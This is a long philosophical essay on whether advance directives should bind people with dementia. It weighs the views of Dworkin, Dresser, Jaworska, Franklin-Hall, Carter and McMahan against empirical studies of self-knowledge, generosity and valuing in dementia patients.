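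There seem to be clear limits on what people can decide for their later selves. A woman may name her daughter as her surrogate or say which care home she would prefer. Dresser notes a more troubling suggestion, that people could agree in advance to take part in research with more than minimal risk after they become incompetent. If someone who had agreed to this now cried and pulled away whenever the researchers came, few people would think that her earlier consent allowed them to continue.

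A competent volunteer may accept the same pain for the sake of others. The difference is that she can stop. Someone who signs for a time when she won't understand the document gives up that protection on behalf of a patient who will need it. Her authority then looks more like a guardian's than an owner's, because a guardian may decide a great deal, but only within limits set by the interests of the person in his care.

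Dworkin would object that Margo, unlike a guardian, was deciding for herself. This objection is stronger for refusals of treatment than for painful research, since a person who refuses antibiotics asks others only to leave her body alone. But it doesn't remove the problem, because Margo would be the one to die of the pneumonia and she can no longer withdraw the refusal.

### The claim that the patient is a new person

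If dementia replaces one person with another, the person who wrote the directive was deciding for somebody else. Dresser bases this more radical argument on the work of Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who thought that identity over time is a matter of degree and depends on connections between a person's memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. If few of these connections remain, she sees no particular reason why the earlier person should decide what happens to the present one, any more than a stranger should.

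But the claim that the patient has become a different person doesn't obviously help the present patient. Dresser retells Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and means to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. If he does ask in middle age, she may think that he can't release her, because she made the promise to a young man who no longer exists. On this reading, the change of person makes the old commitment harder to cancel. Dresser replies by asking why a promise to someone who no longer exists should bind the wife against the strong interests of her present husband.

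The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-known defence of directives against the new-person claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree that if the new individual is a person, nobody else may run her life. But if dementia has left a being that is no longer a person, they think the earlier person has "something like a property right" over it, much as people may decide what happens to their own corpses. In *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body* (2019), Persad defends directives similarly, by appealing to rights over one's body that continue after death.

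Unlike a corpse, however, a patient with advanced dementia can often be hurt or enjoy things. Owning an animal also doesn't entitle people to treat it however they like. And the property right wouldn't cover Margo if she still cares about her painting or anyone around her, and if Jaworska is right that the capacity to care is enough to make someone a person.

Dworkin denies that dementia creates a new person. He thought a competent man's dignity could be at stake in his later dementia only if the dementia was part of his own life. Most of us seem to agree, since a woman visiting her mother who has dementia doesn't think her mother has died and been replaced by a stranger.

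## The case for weighing earlier and present values together

A daughter caring for a mother with dementia may want to consider both what her mother enjoys now and what she used to care about. On the threshold views of Dworkin and Jaworska, only one of these has authority at a time, and Hawkins would ignore the old values in deciding what is good for the mother. Franklin-Hall thinks both can affect what is good for her at once. He argues from everyday cases because he thinks questions of life and death push people towards all-or-nothing answers.

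One of his cases is Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's and has lived for two years in a care home, where he has made friends and enjoys the group activities. He walks around the common areas half undressed and has little privacy in his own room. Since he doesn't seem to mind, the staff find it easiest not to worry about it. His children do worry, because he used to think propriety and privacy were part of living with dignity.

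Another example is Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and still lives at home with the help of aides. Her daughter Claire notices that some family heirlooms are missing and suspects the aides, but then discovers that her mother has been joyfully giving the heirlooms to neighbours and friends. Keeping these things in the family used to mean a lot to Ms. Bell. When Claire reminds her of this, Ms. Bell tends to make a joke and change the subject.

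### Why would past values wait?

Ms. Bell still cares about making people happy, so on Jaworska's view her present outlook determines what is good for her, and her old wish about the heirlooms would matter again only if she stopped caring about anything. Franklin-Hall asks why the wish shouldn't matter before then. If past values can show what is good for a person, why don't they count all along, even for people with no impairment? If they can't, why should they start to count when she loses the ability to care about other things?

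He adds the case of Ms. Henderson, who gave regularly to her church and meant to do so for life, but who has dementia and no longer understands that commitment. On a threshold view, whether the donations are still in her interest depends on whether she still cares about something else, such as her garden. It is hard to see why her garden should matter here, especially if the donations wouldn't take money she needs for things she cares about now.

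Threshold views also have odd results over time. Suppose Ms. Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at eighty-five and stops caring about anything at eighty-eight. On Jaworska's view, keeping them in the family stops being good for her at eighty-five but becomes good for her again at eighty-eight. Claire can foresee this, and people who look after someone's interests normally consider her future interests too. Claire would then have a reason to hide the heirlooms as soon as her mother stops caring about them, to protect an interest that her mother will regain.

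Jaworska could answer much of this by distinguishing the interests a person has from the interests others may act on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that surrogates may set aside an earlier self's conflicting interests, but this doesn't imply that those interests have disappeared. On this reading, Ms. Bell has an interest in the heirlooms throughout, but her present interests prevail in a conflict as long as she can value or care. Ms. Henderson's donations don't conflict with anything, so they can continue. It also isn't strange for earlier interests to take priority only once a person can no longer value or care, since a deputy likewise takes over only when the person in charge can't act.

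The comparison with a deputy explains who should decide, but Franklin-Hall is asking what is good for Ms. Bell and deliberately leaves aside her right to run her own life. If her interest in the heirlooms persists, she loses something whenever one of them goes, and Jaworska has to explain why even a slight present concern should outweigh that loss. Franklin-Hall doubts that the slightest current value always outweighs the weightiest former one. Jaworska's best reply is that a patient who is still a person has a right to have her present interests control her treatment, but this doesn't settle whether Franklin-Hall is right about Ms. Bell's good.

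### Revising a value and losing it

Franklin-Hall calls his view the Revision Model. He starts by asking why we normally ignore people's past values. Derek Parfit badly wanted to be a poet when he was young, but once the desire had gone, he couldn't believe that it gave him a reason to write poems. Someone whose values have changed likewise has reason to ignore the old ones, because he thinks the new ones are better justified. But an observer may share neither set, so she needs another reason to go by the new ones.

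Franklin-Hall thinks we should follow a competent person's present values over her earlier ones because valuing involves a judgment about what is worthwhile, and people make up their minds about this over time. To take someone's judgment seriously, we have to treat her later view as replacing her earlier one. If we weighed everything she had ever valued together, we would ignore that she had reconsidered some of it. The reason can't be that people's judgment improves with experience, because then we could overrule a competent man whose judgment had got worse and follow his more sensible old values.

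This reason applies only if the person has really revised the value. Franklin-Hall says that people are answerable for dropping a value if they can still understand and appreciate the considerations on both sides, so it makes sense to ask them why they changed their minds. They needn't have dropped it deliberately. A man who was too busy to notice his youthful ideals fading is still answerable for losing them if he could still reflect on them.

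If dementia has left someone unable to understand a value she once held, there is no point in asking her why she gave it up. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie: "the disease changed her mind". The old value then remains her last authentic judgment on the matter, and Franklin-Hall calls the interest it supports an enduring interest.

This resembles Dworkin's rule about competent decisions, but the Revision Model applies it to one value at a time and requires only the ability to understand and appreciate that value. Mr. Amato may still be able to revise his views about friendship but not about privacy. If so, both his present enjoyment of company and his old concern for privacy bear on what is good for him.

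*Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) argues that the earlier self's preferences should usually prevail, particularly when the patient can no longer form second-order volitions (wishes about which of her desires to act on) or meaningfully repudiate her old values. Franklin-Hall agrees that she hasn't repudiated them, but he thinks that what she cares about now can still outweigh them.

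Franklin-Hall discusses one of Jaworska's patients, Mr. O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had thought it completely unacceptable to take his own life or refuse life-saving treatment. As Alzheimer's damaged his reasoning, most of his religious beliefs faded, and now, grieving for his wife, he says he is ready to die. If he can no longer understand his old convictions, they should still have some weight. The same holds for someone who still has the concept but has lost the feeling that went with it. Mr. Amato, for example, may know what privacy is but be unable to feel any concern about it.

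Whether a person's earlier values still have authority over her depends on whether she can reconsider them, not on whether she remembers them. Franklin-Hall imagines a woman who loses every memory of her life in an accident but is otherwise unimpaired. Others can tell her what she used to value, and she can consider whether to value it again. As long as she can do this, her old values have no authority over her, and she is answerable for the values she adopts from then on.

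Jaworska could challenge the requirement of feeling. The banker who gave up his ambition may be able to describe what it once meant to him without feeling anything, and so may some patients in the middle stage of dementia. Either a description is enough, and these patients have revised their values, or it isn't, and relatives could hold the banker to his old ambition too. Franklin-Hall could reply with his example of Don, who had meant to stay a bachelor and is now happy with a wife and child. Don finds his old outlook alien, but he can still see how much living without family responsibilities might matter to someone. This understanding is more than repeating a description, though the two would be hard to tell apart in conversation. Franklin-Hall admits that the difference may be one of degree.

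The argument also has a gap, because lacking the usual reason to ignore an old value doesn't give us a reason to honour it. Franklin-Hall fills the gap with intuitions. Most people would make sacrifices now to protect what they value in case they lose the ability to care about it. It also seems possible to harm a man with dementia by destroying the manuscript of his last book, even if he has forgotten it. This example has the same weakness as Dworkin's sailor, because destroying the manuscript could betray the man without making his life any worse. Franklin-Hall is willing to say that the man's interest in the book isn't part of his well-being, but then we need some other way to weigh it against his comfort.

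### Which old values last, and what to do when they conflict

Many earlier values stop applying because the conditions they depended on no longer hold. Wendy Mitchell, who wrote a memoir about living with early dementia, used to love the bustle of a city and now spends hours looking at a view. If she valued the city for how it made her feel, Franklin-Hall would say that the old value no longer applies, whether or not she can still understand it. He also discounts values that rest on false predictions, so a person's refusal of treatment counts for less if they wrongly expected to be miserable.

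Mr. Amato's children therefore need to know why he valued privacy. If he was just embarrassed for others to see him undressed, his concern no longer applies once he stops feeling embarrassed. If he thought that a dignified life required others to keep him clothed even after he had stopped caring, it still applies. He may never have considered the question. Ms. Bell's old wish is easier to interpret because it was about the family and its heirlooms rather than her own feelings.

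When a lasting value conflicts with a present one, Franklin-Hall asks the surrogate to imagine the patient as she was just before her impairments began. The surrogate then considers what that earlier woman would want if she could observe the patient's present life, sympathised with what the patient cares about now, and knew that she was about to live that life herself. He acknowledges that the method may seem to favour the past, but he sees no alternative, since only the unimpaired person can consider both outlooks.

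The method seems fair to both sides, but surrogates will rarely have much evidence for applying it. Claire knows what her mother thought about the heirlooms, but very little about what her mother would have thought after watching herself give them away so happily. Claire isn't eager to inherit them, but a daughter who was could easily imagine her mother telling her to lock the cabinet.

### Two objections to counting the past

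For Hawkins, what is good for a person depends on how that person responds, or would respond, at the time. Franklin-Hall replies with two stories about Jay, who abandoned his family and, many years later, writes to his daughter Kate to apologise. In one story, Kate forgives him, but he dies without finding out. Hawkins can say that this was good for Jay, since he would have been pleased to know. In the other, Kate leaves a message forgiving him. Jay hears and understands it, but he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies before he recovers. Hawkins has to say that Kate's forgiveness did him no good.

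Franklin-Hall thinks this is the wrong verdict. When we imagine how Jay would have reacted in the first story, we picture him sober and rested, because we want his real opinion. So we should also consult his stable outlook rather than his passing mood in the second story. Franklin-Hall says it is "a short step" from there to the Revision Model, on which a person's authentic outlook can include values that she lost without revising them.

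The cases of Jay and Mr. Amato differ more than Franklin-Hall suggests. Jay still has the values that his illness obscures, and they would presumably show themselves again if he felt better, whereas Mr. Amato's concern for privacy may be gone for good. The stories give Hawkins a reason to revise her principle, but she could revise it to refer to a person's stable present values, and past ones would still be irrelevant. Franklin-Hall recognises this option, and he ends by appealing to how people talk. If a devoted grandmother can't recognise her grandchildren, her family will probably say that she isn't herself, not that she has changed her mind about them. This is true, but they might say it to express their own loss, without any view about what is good for her now.

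Another objection is that the Revision Model stigmatises people with dementia by treating others as caretakers of who they used to be. Franklin-Hall quotes Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years and writes, "I am who I am now". He replies that an interest rooted in the past doesn't make someone less of a person, any more than an interest in the future does. He adds that a patient may have an enduring interest that others aren't justified in enforcing. Dressing Mr. Amato by force, for example, might do him more harm than good. Many people in the early stages of dementia would also be comforted to know that their families will remember what they valued. Bryden can clearly reflect on her past outlook, so the Revision Model would treat her present one as authoritative.

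### Carter's test of alienation

Carter also draws on evidence from before and after the illness, but she imagines a different woman making the judgment. Her test adapts the philosopher John Christman's idea that an attitude is authentic if the person wouldn't deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it across a variety of circumstances. Margo can't reflect in this way, but Christman allows the reflection to be hypothetical. Carter therefore has the surrogate do it for her, using Margo's behaviour, stated preferences and general disposition.

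A surrogate who imagined Margo as she was before her decline would conclude that she would stand by her directive. Carter objects that the earlier Margo wouldn't know what it is like to live with dementia, and asks instead what the present Margo would think if she could reflect. Since the present Margo is happy every day, she would probably accept her contentment and feel alienated from the directive. Carter would therefore overrule the directive because it is no longer authentic.

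Carter leaves out circumstances in which Margo doesn't have dementia, though a sceptic might want them included. She argues that there is no cure, so a Margo without dementia will never exist to feel alienated. By contrast, Dworkin's delirious Jehovah's Witness can recover, so his surrogate should ask what he would think without the delirium. Carter grants that the ability to reflect might itself make Margo start to care about the shape of her life, but she wants surrogates to consider only concerns that Margo now shows some sign of having.

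Her answer to the sceptic creates a problem for her own test. A Margo who can reflect on her directive is as impossible as a Margo without dementia, because the illness prevents her from reflecting. If impossible circumstances don't matter, the surrogate can only ask whether Margo's present attitudes are stable. That question is still useful, but it makes the test much closer to following Margo's present wishes than its reference to reflection suggests.

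Carter doesn't discard directives, though. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation both because she didn't want to live with dementia longer than necessary and because resuscitation is violent and unlikely to work for a frail patient. Her contentment undermines the first reason, but nothing suggests that she has become more willing to suffer pain for a small chance of survival, so doctors should honour the refusal. Carter also imagines someone who refused a treatment because it would probably leave them incontinent. That refusal stands unless they have since had episodes of incontinence that didn't seem to bother them. Carter therefore wants people to record their reasons in their directives, which would also help a surrogate who followed Franklin-Hall.

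Carter and Franklin-Hall would probably disagree about Mr. Amato. Carter would take his calm about being half undressed as good evidence that his old value is no longer authentic. Franklin-Hall would say it may show only that he can no longer appreciate the value, in which case it is still his.

### Weaker concern between distant stages of a life

Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher, approaches these conflicts through prudential concern, the special concern people have for what happens to themselves. We usually assume that you should care about your future simply because it is yours. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan argues that your concern should also depend on how closely your mind now is connected to your mind later. DeGrazia (2003), in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, explains that on McMahan's theory we are embodied minds, and we survive as long as enough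 of the same brain can still produce consciousness. On this view, Margo is still the woman who signed the directive, but the psychological ties between the two stages of her life may be so weak that at each stage she has only a slight prudential stake in the other.

The interests of the earlier self and the present patient then conflict much as two people's do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the patient is still a person, her rights favour her present interests. If she isn't, McMahan sides with the earlier self. He calls the earlier self "higher" because she is rational and autonomous and her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. He also thinks a severely demented patient has no strong interest in staying alive. This fits his wider theory, which, as DeGrazia explains, implies that death harms nonpersons less than persons.

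The verdict is surprising, because weak ties ought to weaken the earlier self's claim as well. If what happens to Margo is of little prudential concern to the woman who signed the directive, it is unclear why that woman's interest in how Margo's life ends should matter so much. McMahan's argument works only if that interest is about the shape of the earlier life, and if the illness is closely enough tied to that life to spoil it.

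David DeGrazia has suggested that people can strengthen their concern for a later stage of their lives by seeing it as a true part of their own life story. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska replies that prudential concern is a requirement of rationality, not a choice, and that nobody acquires it for a stranger by including the stranger in their story. Her reply is more convincing for a stranger than for one's own future, where there is at least an identity to build on.

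Jaworska accepts McMahan's account for the sake of argument but rejects his conclusion. In an unpublished paper, *Vanishing Persons and the Authority of the Former Self*, she considers a patient who is no longer a person. If the earlier self only weakly preferred to die, because she didn't want to complicate her relationships with relatives she didn't much care about, the patient's substantial interest in living should prevail. More controversially, Jaworska thinks that the patient's vital interest in surviving outweighs even a serious earlier interest in the life story, since dementia at the end can do only limited damage to that story.

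The extent of the damage depends partly on how long the dementia lasts. A woman who had dementia from 55, about the real Margo's age, until 75 would have spent more than a quarter of her life with it. Jaworska also has to explain why survival is vital to a patient who may have little connection to the person she will be next year. She could say that affections and temperament, like memories, connect people over time, so a patient who loves the same people every day has strong ties to her future. But the same affections might also connect her to the woman who signed the directive, which would make it harder to treat that woman's interests as someone else's.

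### Ms. Bell's clock

Suppose Ms. Bell is about to give a neighbour a clock that has been in her family for generations. She no longer understands why keeping it mattered, and Claire could quietly put it away. Franklin-Hall doesn't prescribe an answer for cases like hers, and the other philosophers don't discuss her, so the verdicts below are applications of their views. They concern only Ms. Bell and leave out what the rest of the family might want.

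| View | What decides the matter | The clock |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Her last judgment about what makes her life good | Keep it, since her pleasure in giving counts for less |
| Jaworska, while Ms. Bell can value or care | What she values or cares about now | Let her give it away |
| Hawkins | What she responds to now, or will later | Let her give it away |
| Franklin-Hall | What she would have wanted before her illness if she had seen and sympathised with her present life | Probably keep it, and let her give away other things |
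| Carter | Her settled disposition now, unless she would repudiate it on reflection | Let her give it away, unless she shows signs of the old attachment |
| McMahan, if she is no longer a person | The interests of the longer, more unified part of her life | Keep it |
| Jaworska, if she is no longer a person | How serious or vital each interest is | Probably keep it, since giving it away isn't vital to her |

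McMahan and Jaworska disagree about the antibiotics but probably not about the clock, because Ms. Bell's life doesn't depend on giving it away. Franklin-Hall's verdict depends on what Ms. Bell means by her joke. She may be hiding that she can't follow Claire. Or she may understand and have decided that a clock isn't worth a quarrel, in which case she has revised her old value and Franklin-Hall would let her give it away too. He says that, except in the most severe cases, nobody can reasonably infer an enduring interest without talking to the patient about her past outlook, so Claire should ask her again on a good day.

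## The evidence on what survives memory loss

Karin Jongsma, a bioethicist in Utrecht, and her colleagues doubt that people with dementia can tell us much more than what they want at the moment. Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, explains that Jongsma and her colleagues distinguish preferences, which grow out of values a person has developed over time, from wishes, which come and go. They think people with dementia still have wishes but probably can't value things in the way that a new preference about their care would require. If they are right, Jaworska's patients have only passing wishes to set against their advance directives.

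De Boer (2016) quotes a Dutch television interview that shows how hard the distinction is to apply. Frans Nuijts, a 77-year-old man with dementia, said he felt great and could live another twenty years. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once said he would want to die, Nuijts asked whether this was serious. The interviewer said it was in his directive. Nuijts answered that everybody makes a mistake now and then, and that dying now was out of the question.

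Calling the directive a mistake means judging an earlier decision, which goes beyond wanting to live. But Nuijts may not have remembered making the decision, and a good-humoured man might say the same thing to get out of an awkward conversation. It would have helped to ask him what the mistake was. If he had answered, for instance, that he had expected to be miserable and wasn't, he would have been giving a reason and correcting a prediction.

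De Boer links such changes to what researchers call a response shift. People who fall ill often rate their quality of life higher than they expected to, because their standards, their values or their idea of a good life have changed. Jongsma's group doubts that this happens in dementia. Nuijts might sound equally cheerful whether he has adapted to his illness or can no longer grasp what he used to think.

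### Losing a value and choosing to drop it

Jongsma, Kars and van Delden, in *Dementia and advance directives*, call this the difference between "choosing" and "losing". Sergeant reports Jongsma's example of an athlete who can't run after an accident, decides to give up running and comes to value other things. Nobody should hold him to his old ambition. Jongsma and her colleagues doubt that others should treat a patient with dementia the same way, because she can no longer care about what she used to value.

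Sergeant replies with a story about Carl, a 60-year-old schoolteacher who looked after his grandmother when he was a teenager. By the end she no longer recognised him, and he later told his doctor that he wouldn't want life-extending care if he ever reached that stage. A car crash then destroys his memory of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of the instruction, he says that recognising his family no longer seems relevant to how his life should end. Carl didn't choose to forget his grandmother, but his doctor should surely go by what he says now.

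Sergeant then replaces the crash with Alzheimer's, which takes away the same memories. Carl enjoys the company of other patients, listens to the birds and reads the newspaper. He says things are simpler now, but he has learned to enjoy what he has left. Sergeant argues that if the unchosen loss didn't matter after the crash, it can't matter with Alzheimer's.

The crash case does refute the idea that people have to choose a change in their values before others should respect it. But after the crash, Carl hears about his old wish, understands it and rejects it. Most people drop their values in no better way, and Franklin-Hall would say that Carl has revised his. With Alzheimer's, Carl can clearly judge that his present life is worth living, but it is less clear that he could take in a reminder about his grandmother and see why her decline had once frightened him. Jongsma's contrast is most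 plausible for patients who can't do that.

Sergeant also invented what Carl says. Carl says he has learned to enjoy a simpler life, so he is comparing it with an earlier one, and almost anyone would agree that he values it. But a thought experiment can't establish how many patients can say such things.

Sergeant therefore also cites research with patients. Some caregivers have brought out the values of people with dementia by talking with them, and some patients keep some control over their lives by concentrating on the present. The conversations are better evidence of valuing, though a caregiver who helps a patient find the words may also supply some of the values.

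Sergeant would have surrogates work out what the patient would want now if she could still reason well enough to decide, which is close to Jaworska's proposal. But once a patient can no longer value anything, Sergeant, unlike Jaworska, would follow the advance directive only if it fits the patient's present interests.

### Telling a value from a want

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "valuing" means. Jongsma's group says that people develop values over time and reflect on them, and few patients in the middle stage could do that with a new value. Sergeant prefers an account by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which someone who values a thing believes that it is valuable, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and has feelings about it that she thinks are appropriate. Jaworska's research volunteer, who said that she would help other people if she could, probably meets this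 standard.

Sergeant thinks Margo can count as valuing too, because she enjoys and regularly seeks out parts of her life, such as talking with people she loves. But this isn't enough to show that she values them, since people also seek out things they merely like, and Scheffler's account requires more than regular pursuit.

Besides asking a patient for a reason, a surrogate can test whether her view responds to facts. Suppose she wants to stay at home because nobody else would feed the cat. If her son offers to take the cat and she begins to reconsider, her wish depended on a reason. It is also a good sign if she reaches the same judgment on different days, when people ask in different words. People also sometimes give up what they want for the sake of what they value, which is hard to explain as mere liking.

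Psychologists have often measured things that are easier to score than valuing, such as whether patients can describe their own personalities, share money or give the same answer twice. A patient could do all of these without valuing anything in Jaworska's sense. A man may be stubborn without knowing it, or know it without thinking stubbornness is good. So it matters a great deal which ability a study tested.

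### What people without memories know about themselves

Stanley Klein, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has studied what people with damaged memories know about their own personalities. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., who temporarily lost access to her episodic memories after a head injury. She rated her traits during the amnesia and again after it passed, and the two sets of ratings agreed. A sceptic could say that the injury spared some older memories, and that she worked out her personality from those.

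This explanation doesn't work for D.B., whom Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002) discuss in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*. The science journalist Zimmer writes in *the unwritten self* that D.B. was 75 when he had a heart attack and lost his pulse for a few minutes. The resulting brain damage left him unable to recall anything he had done or experienced before then. Klein gave him a list of 60 traits and asked how much each applied to him. In later work, Klein counts D.B. among the patients who can't retrieve any episodic memories but still know what they are like.

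Another case is K.C., a patient with profound amnesia for events whom the memory researcher Endel Tulving described in 1993. Klein treats his case as evidence that someone in this condition can even update what he knows about his personality. One explanation is that people store summaries, such as "I am usually patient", separately from memories of the events behind them. Klein and Gangi review several such cases in *The multiplicity of self* and find the summaries largely intact where recollection is damaged.

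R.J.'s case is different because he has autism and did not lose his memories through illness or injury. When researchers asked him about ordinary objects, such as whether a lemon is sour, his answers didn't correlate with those of other people of the same mental age, but his answers about his own personality were reliable and accurate. This suggests that people may learn about themselves partly separately from how they learn about objects, but it provides little evidence about what dementia spares.

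K.R. is the most relevant patient here because she had Alzheimer's. In *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) describe her as a 76-year-old former school counsellor who scored 9 out of 30 on the MMSE, a short test of memory and orientation. She couldn't name a pencil or draw a clock face, and she sometimes believed that her late husband was alive. The researchers read her a list of traits, such as "stubborn", and asked whether each described her, then repeated the test two weeks later. Her answers were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.86 out of a possible 1.

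But her answers hardly matched other people's ratings of her. The correlation was 0.31 with her daughter's ratings and −0.11 with her caregiver's, and neither was statistically significant. K.R.'s family said that her personality had changed dramatically during the illness, so the researchers asked her daughter to rate her as she had been before it. The correlation rose to 0.59, and with her son-in-law's ratings of her former personality it was 0.79, so K.R. had kept an accurate picture of what she used to be like.

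The researchers then checked whether she could learn about anyone new. She described her daughter well, and her ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the daughter's own. She had met her caregiver after her diagnosis and had known him for two and a half years, but her two descriptions of him barely agreed with each other or with his description of himself. Two healthy women of about her age in the same home described him well.

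K.R. is one patient, and her relatives rated her former personality from memory. A daughter upset by the change might remember her mother's old personality as more different from the present one than it was. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless K.R. was drawing on old knowledge about herself that she could no longer update.

Alzheimer's had changed K.R.'s personality, but her knowledge of her earlier traits had survived. No one asked her whether she thought those traits were good ones to have, so her answers don't show that she still valued anything. They do make it more believable that Mrs. Rogoff still knew she was a fine cook.

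K.R.'s case also complicates a surrogate's job. Suppose a patient who once prized her independence now follows her daughter from room to room and is happy only in company. If her daughter asks whether she is an independent person, she may say yes, as K.R. might have. That answer describes her past, so the daughter shouldn't treat it as renewed support for an advance directive based on independence. It would be better to ask about her present situation, such as whether it is good to have someone there at breakfast.

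Klein and his co-authors wrote in 2003 that nobody had documented a person who lost knowledge of their own traits while keeping other components of the self. In *Impaired personal trait knowledge, but spared other-person trait knowledge* (2016), Marquine, Grilli and colleagues described someone with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, who had trouble judging their own traits but could still judge another person's. So knowledge of one's own traits can fail too, and whether it does seems to depend on where the damage is.

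### Giving money away

In *Prosocial capabilities in Alzheimer's patients*, Bosch-Domènech, Nagel and Sánchez-Andrés tested behaviour instead of self-description at a hospital in Alicante. They used the Dictator Game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who can only accept. A purely selfish player would keep everything. The game is simple enough for people with memory problems to follow, and it doesn't require them to guess how anyone will react.

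The researchers compared 23 people with very mild or mild Alzheimer's, 15 with mild cognitive impairment (a memory problem that falls short of dementia) and 25 healthy people of roughly similar age. Each participant sat behind a cardboard screen with ten one-euro coins and put whatever they wanted to give into an envelope. They did this three times, first for an unknown person in another room, then for a stranger who came in briefly so that the two could see each other, and finally for the Red Cross.

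| Average gift out of €10 | Unknown person | Stranger they had seen | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | €6.52 | €6.69 | €8.04 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | €6.59 | €6.42 | €8.52 |
| Healthy controls | €6.44 | €6.48 | €8.24 |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any round. With groups this small, they could have missed a modest difference, but the averages for the Alzheimer's patients and the healthy controls were never more than 21 cents apart. All three groups gave more to the Red Cross than to a stranger. Among the Alzheimer's patients, 48 per cent gave more to the charity than to the stranger they had seen, compared with 44 per cent of the controls.

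Everyone was unusually generous. In earlier experiments, mostly with students, players gave about a quarter of the money to a stranger. The researchers suggest that age and the setting may each explain some of the difference. Some participants said that they hadn't earned the money and couldn't justify taking it home from a hospital, so they may have given it away as much to avoid the discomfort of keeping it as to do good. The game is also poorly suited to detecting a loss of generosity, because nearly everyone who plays it in this setting gives generously.

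It is unclear whether the patients valued helping people or were just being polite. The larger gifts to the Red Cross suggest that they noticed who would benefit and acted on it, but the Red Cross always came last, and the researchers didn't test whether the order mattered. A patient who gave eight euros might have judged it wrong to keep more, or she might have given out of politeness, as people do when somebody holds out a collection tin. If the researchers had asked the participants why they gave, and whether it would have been all right to keep everything, they would have learned something about moral judgment as well as behaviour.

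The experiment is therefore evidence only that social preferences survive in early Alzheimer's, whereas Dworkin and Jaworska disagree mostly about the middle stage. The researchers recommend repeating the game with people further into the disease. Like Jaworska, they note that the disease is late to reach the prefrontal areas involved in decisions. They also write that patients keep their values, but for this they cite Sabat, on whom Jaworska also drew, rather than their own data.

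### Giving the same answer twice

Decisions about care are very different from a task with ten coins and an envelope. To find out whether patients keep their preferences about care, researchers have to ask the same people more than once, but consistent answers wouldn't be enough. K.R. described her personality very consistently, yet she was mostly wrong about what she was like at the time. A stated preference about care could likewise survive without guiding anything the patient does. She might say at every interview that she would never live in a care home, because she had always said so, while settling happily into one.

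Answers that change are no easier to interpret. A woman who says on Monday that she wants to stay at home and on Friday that she wants to move may have no settled view. She may also have understood the question on only one of the days, or been lonelier on Friday. The example of the cat is useful here too. If her answer changes whenever someone changes a relevant fact, but not when they only change the wording, it looks like a preference with a reason behind it.

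Interviews show a gap between what people with dementia fear and what they want now. *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning*, a qualitative study of patients and their relatives, reports that people's ideas about future care often drew on frightening images of dementia. One participant with dementia said that being completely demented would be "the end of the story". Relatives found it especially hard to choose between recorded preferences and present wishes. One woman living at home had said that she didn't want to be resuscitated or sent to hospital, and then she had a fall. The study shows that such conflicts happen, but we can't tell from interviews like these how often patients change their minds.

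People with early dementia also write directives about a state they haven't reached, so dementia by itself doesn't give them the experience Carter thinks the healthy Margo lacked. De Boer adds that people generally underestimate how far their preferences and values will change, which is a reason to treat old predictions carefully but not to think that whatever replaces them is a value.

Jongsma and colleagues think researchers should be just as careful about contentment, which Hawkins and Carter both rely on. They point out that there are few reliable ways to measure happiness in dementia, and that some studies find annoyance, frustration and boredom. So we may not know whether patients who seem happy are happy. This is a fair warning against judging patients' happiness from a brief look. But the same uncertainty applies to patients who seem unhappy, and it would be odd to hold it only against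 those who seem to want to live.

Jongsma and her colleagues also deny that a diagnosis shows what a patient can do. Some critics of directives had cited a finding that 40 per cent of people with mild cognitive impairment lack the capacity to make decisions about research. Jongsma and her colleagues reply that assessors still have to look at the individual, and that in several studies people with dementia answered open questions meaningfully. That is in slight tension with the view that such patients have only wishes, since an open question is a good way to find out whether somebody has a reason. Jaworska's volunteer may well have lacked the capacity to consent to a study, but she could still say why it was worth joining.

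### When memory lasts and concern for others fails

In *Do You Remember Who You Are?*, Gligorov and Langston (2021) compare Alzheimer's with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that first affects the front and sides of the brain and causes very different early losses. People with this variant keep their memory fairly well at first, but become impulsive, apathetic or cold towards their families. They may repeat rituals, take up strange diets or lose their manners, and some change their politics or religion. They usually have little idea that they have changed, and relatives may not realise that the change is an illness until it becomes extreme.

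Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia together suggest that remembering one's life and caring about things are fairly separate abilities, because each can fail while the other largely survives. The two diseases do overlap, since Alzheimer's also brings apathy, anxiety and less conscientious behaviour, and frontotemporal dementia can impair memory to some degree. Jaworska's argument requires only that valuing can survive when memory fails, but the separation is easier to believe because frontotemporal dementia shows the reverse pattern.

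The evidence also shows that memory is a poor guide to a person's standing, whether memory is lost or intact. A man in the early stages of dementia may know the date, remember his wedding and be able to describe the life he once hoped to lead, but feel nothing when his wife cries. On a quick reading of Dworkin's test, he is better placed than Margo to see his life as a whole. On Jaworska's later account, he may have stopped caring about his wife, although he remembers everything about her.

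New enthusiasms are another symptom, and Gligorov and Langston give an obsession with painting as one example. Margo had Alzheimer's, so her daily painting may not have been a symptom. But some patients paint with great energy because of their disease, so their painting is weak evidence that they value it.

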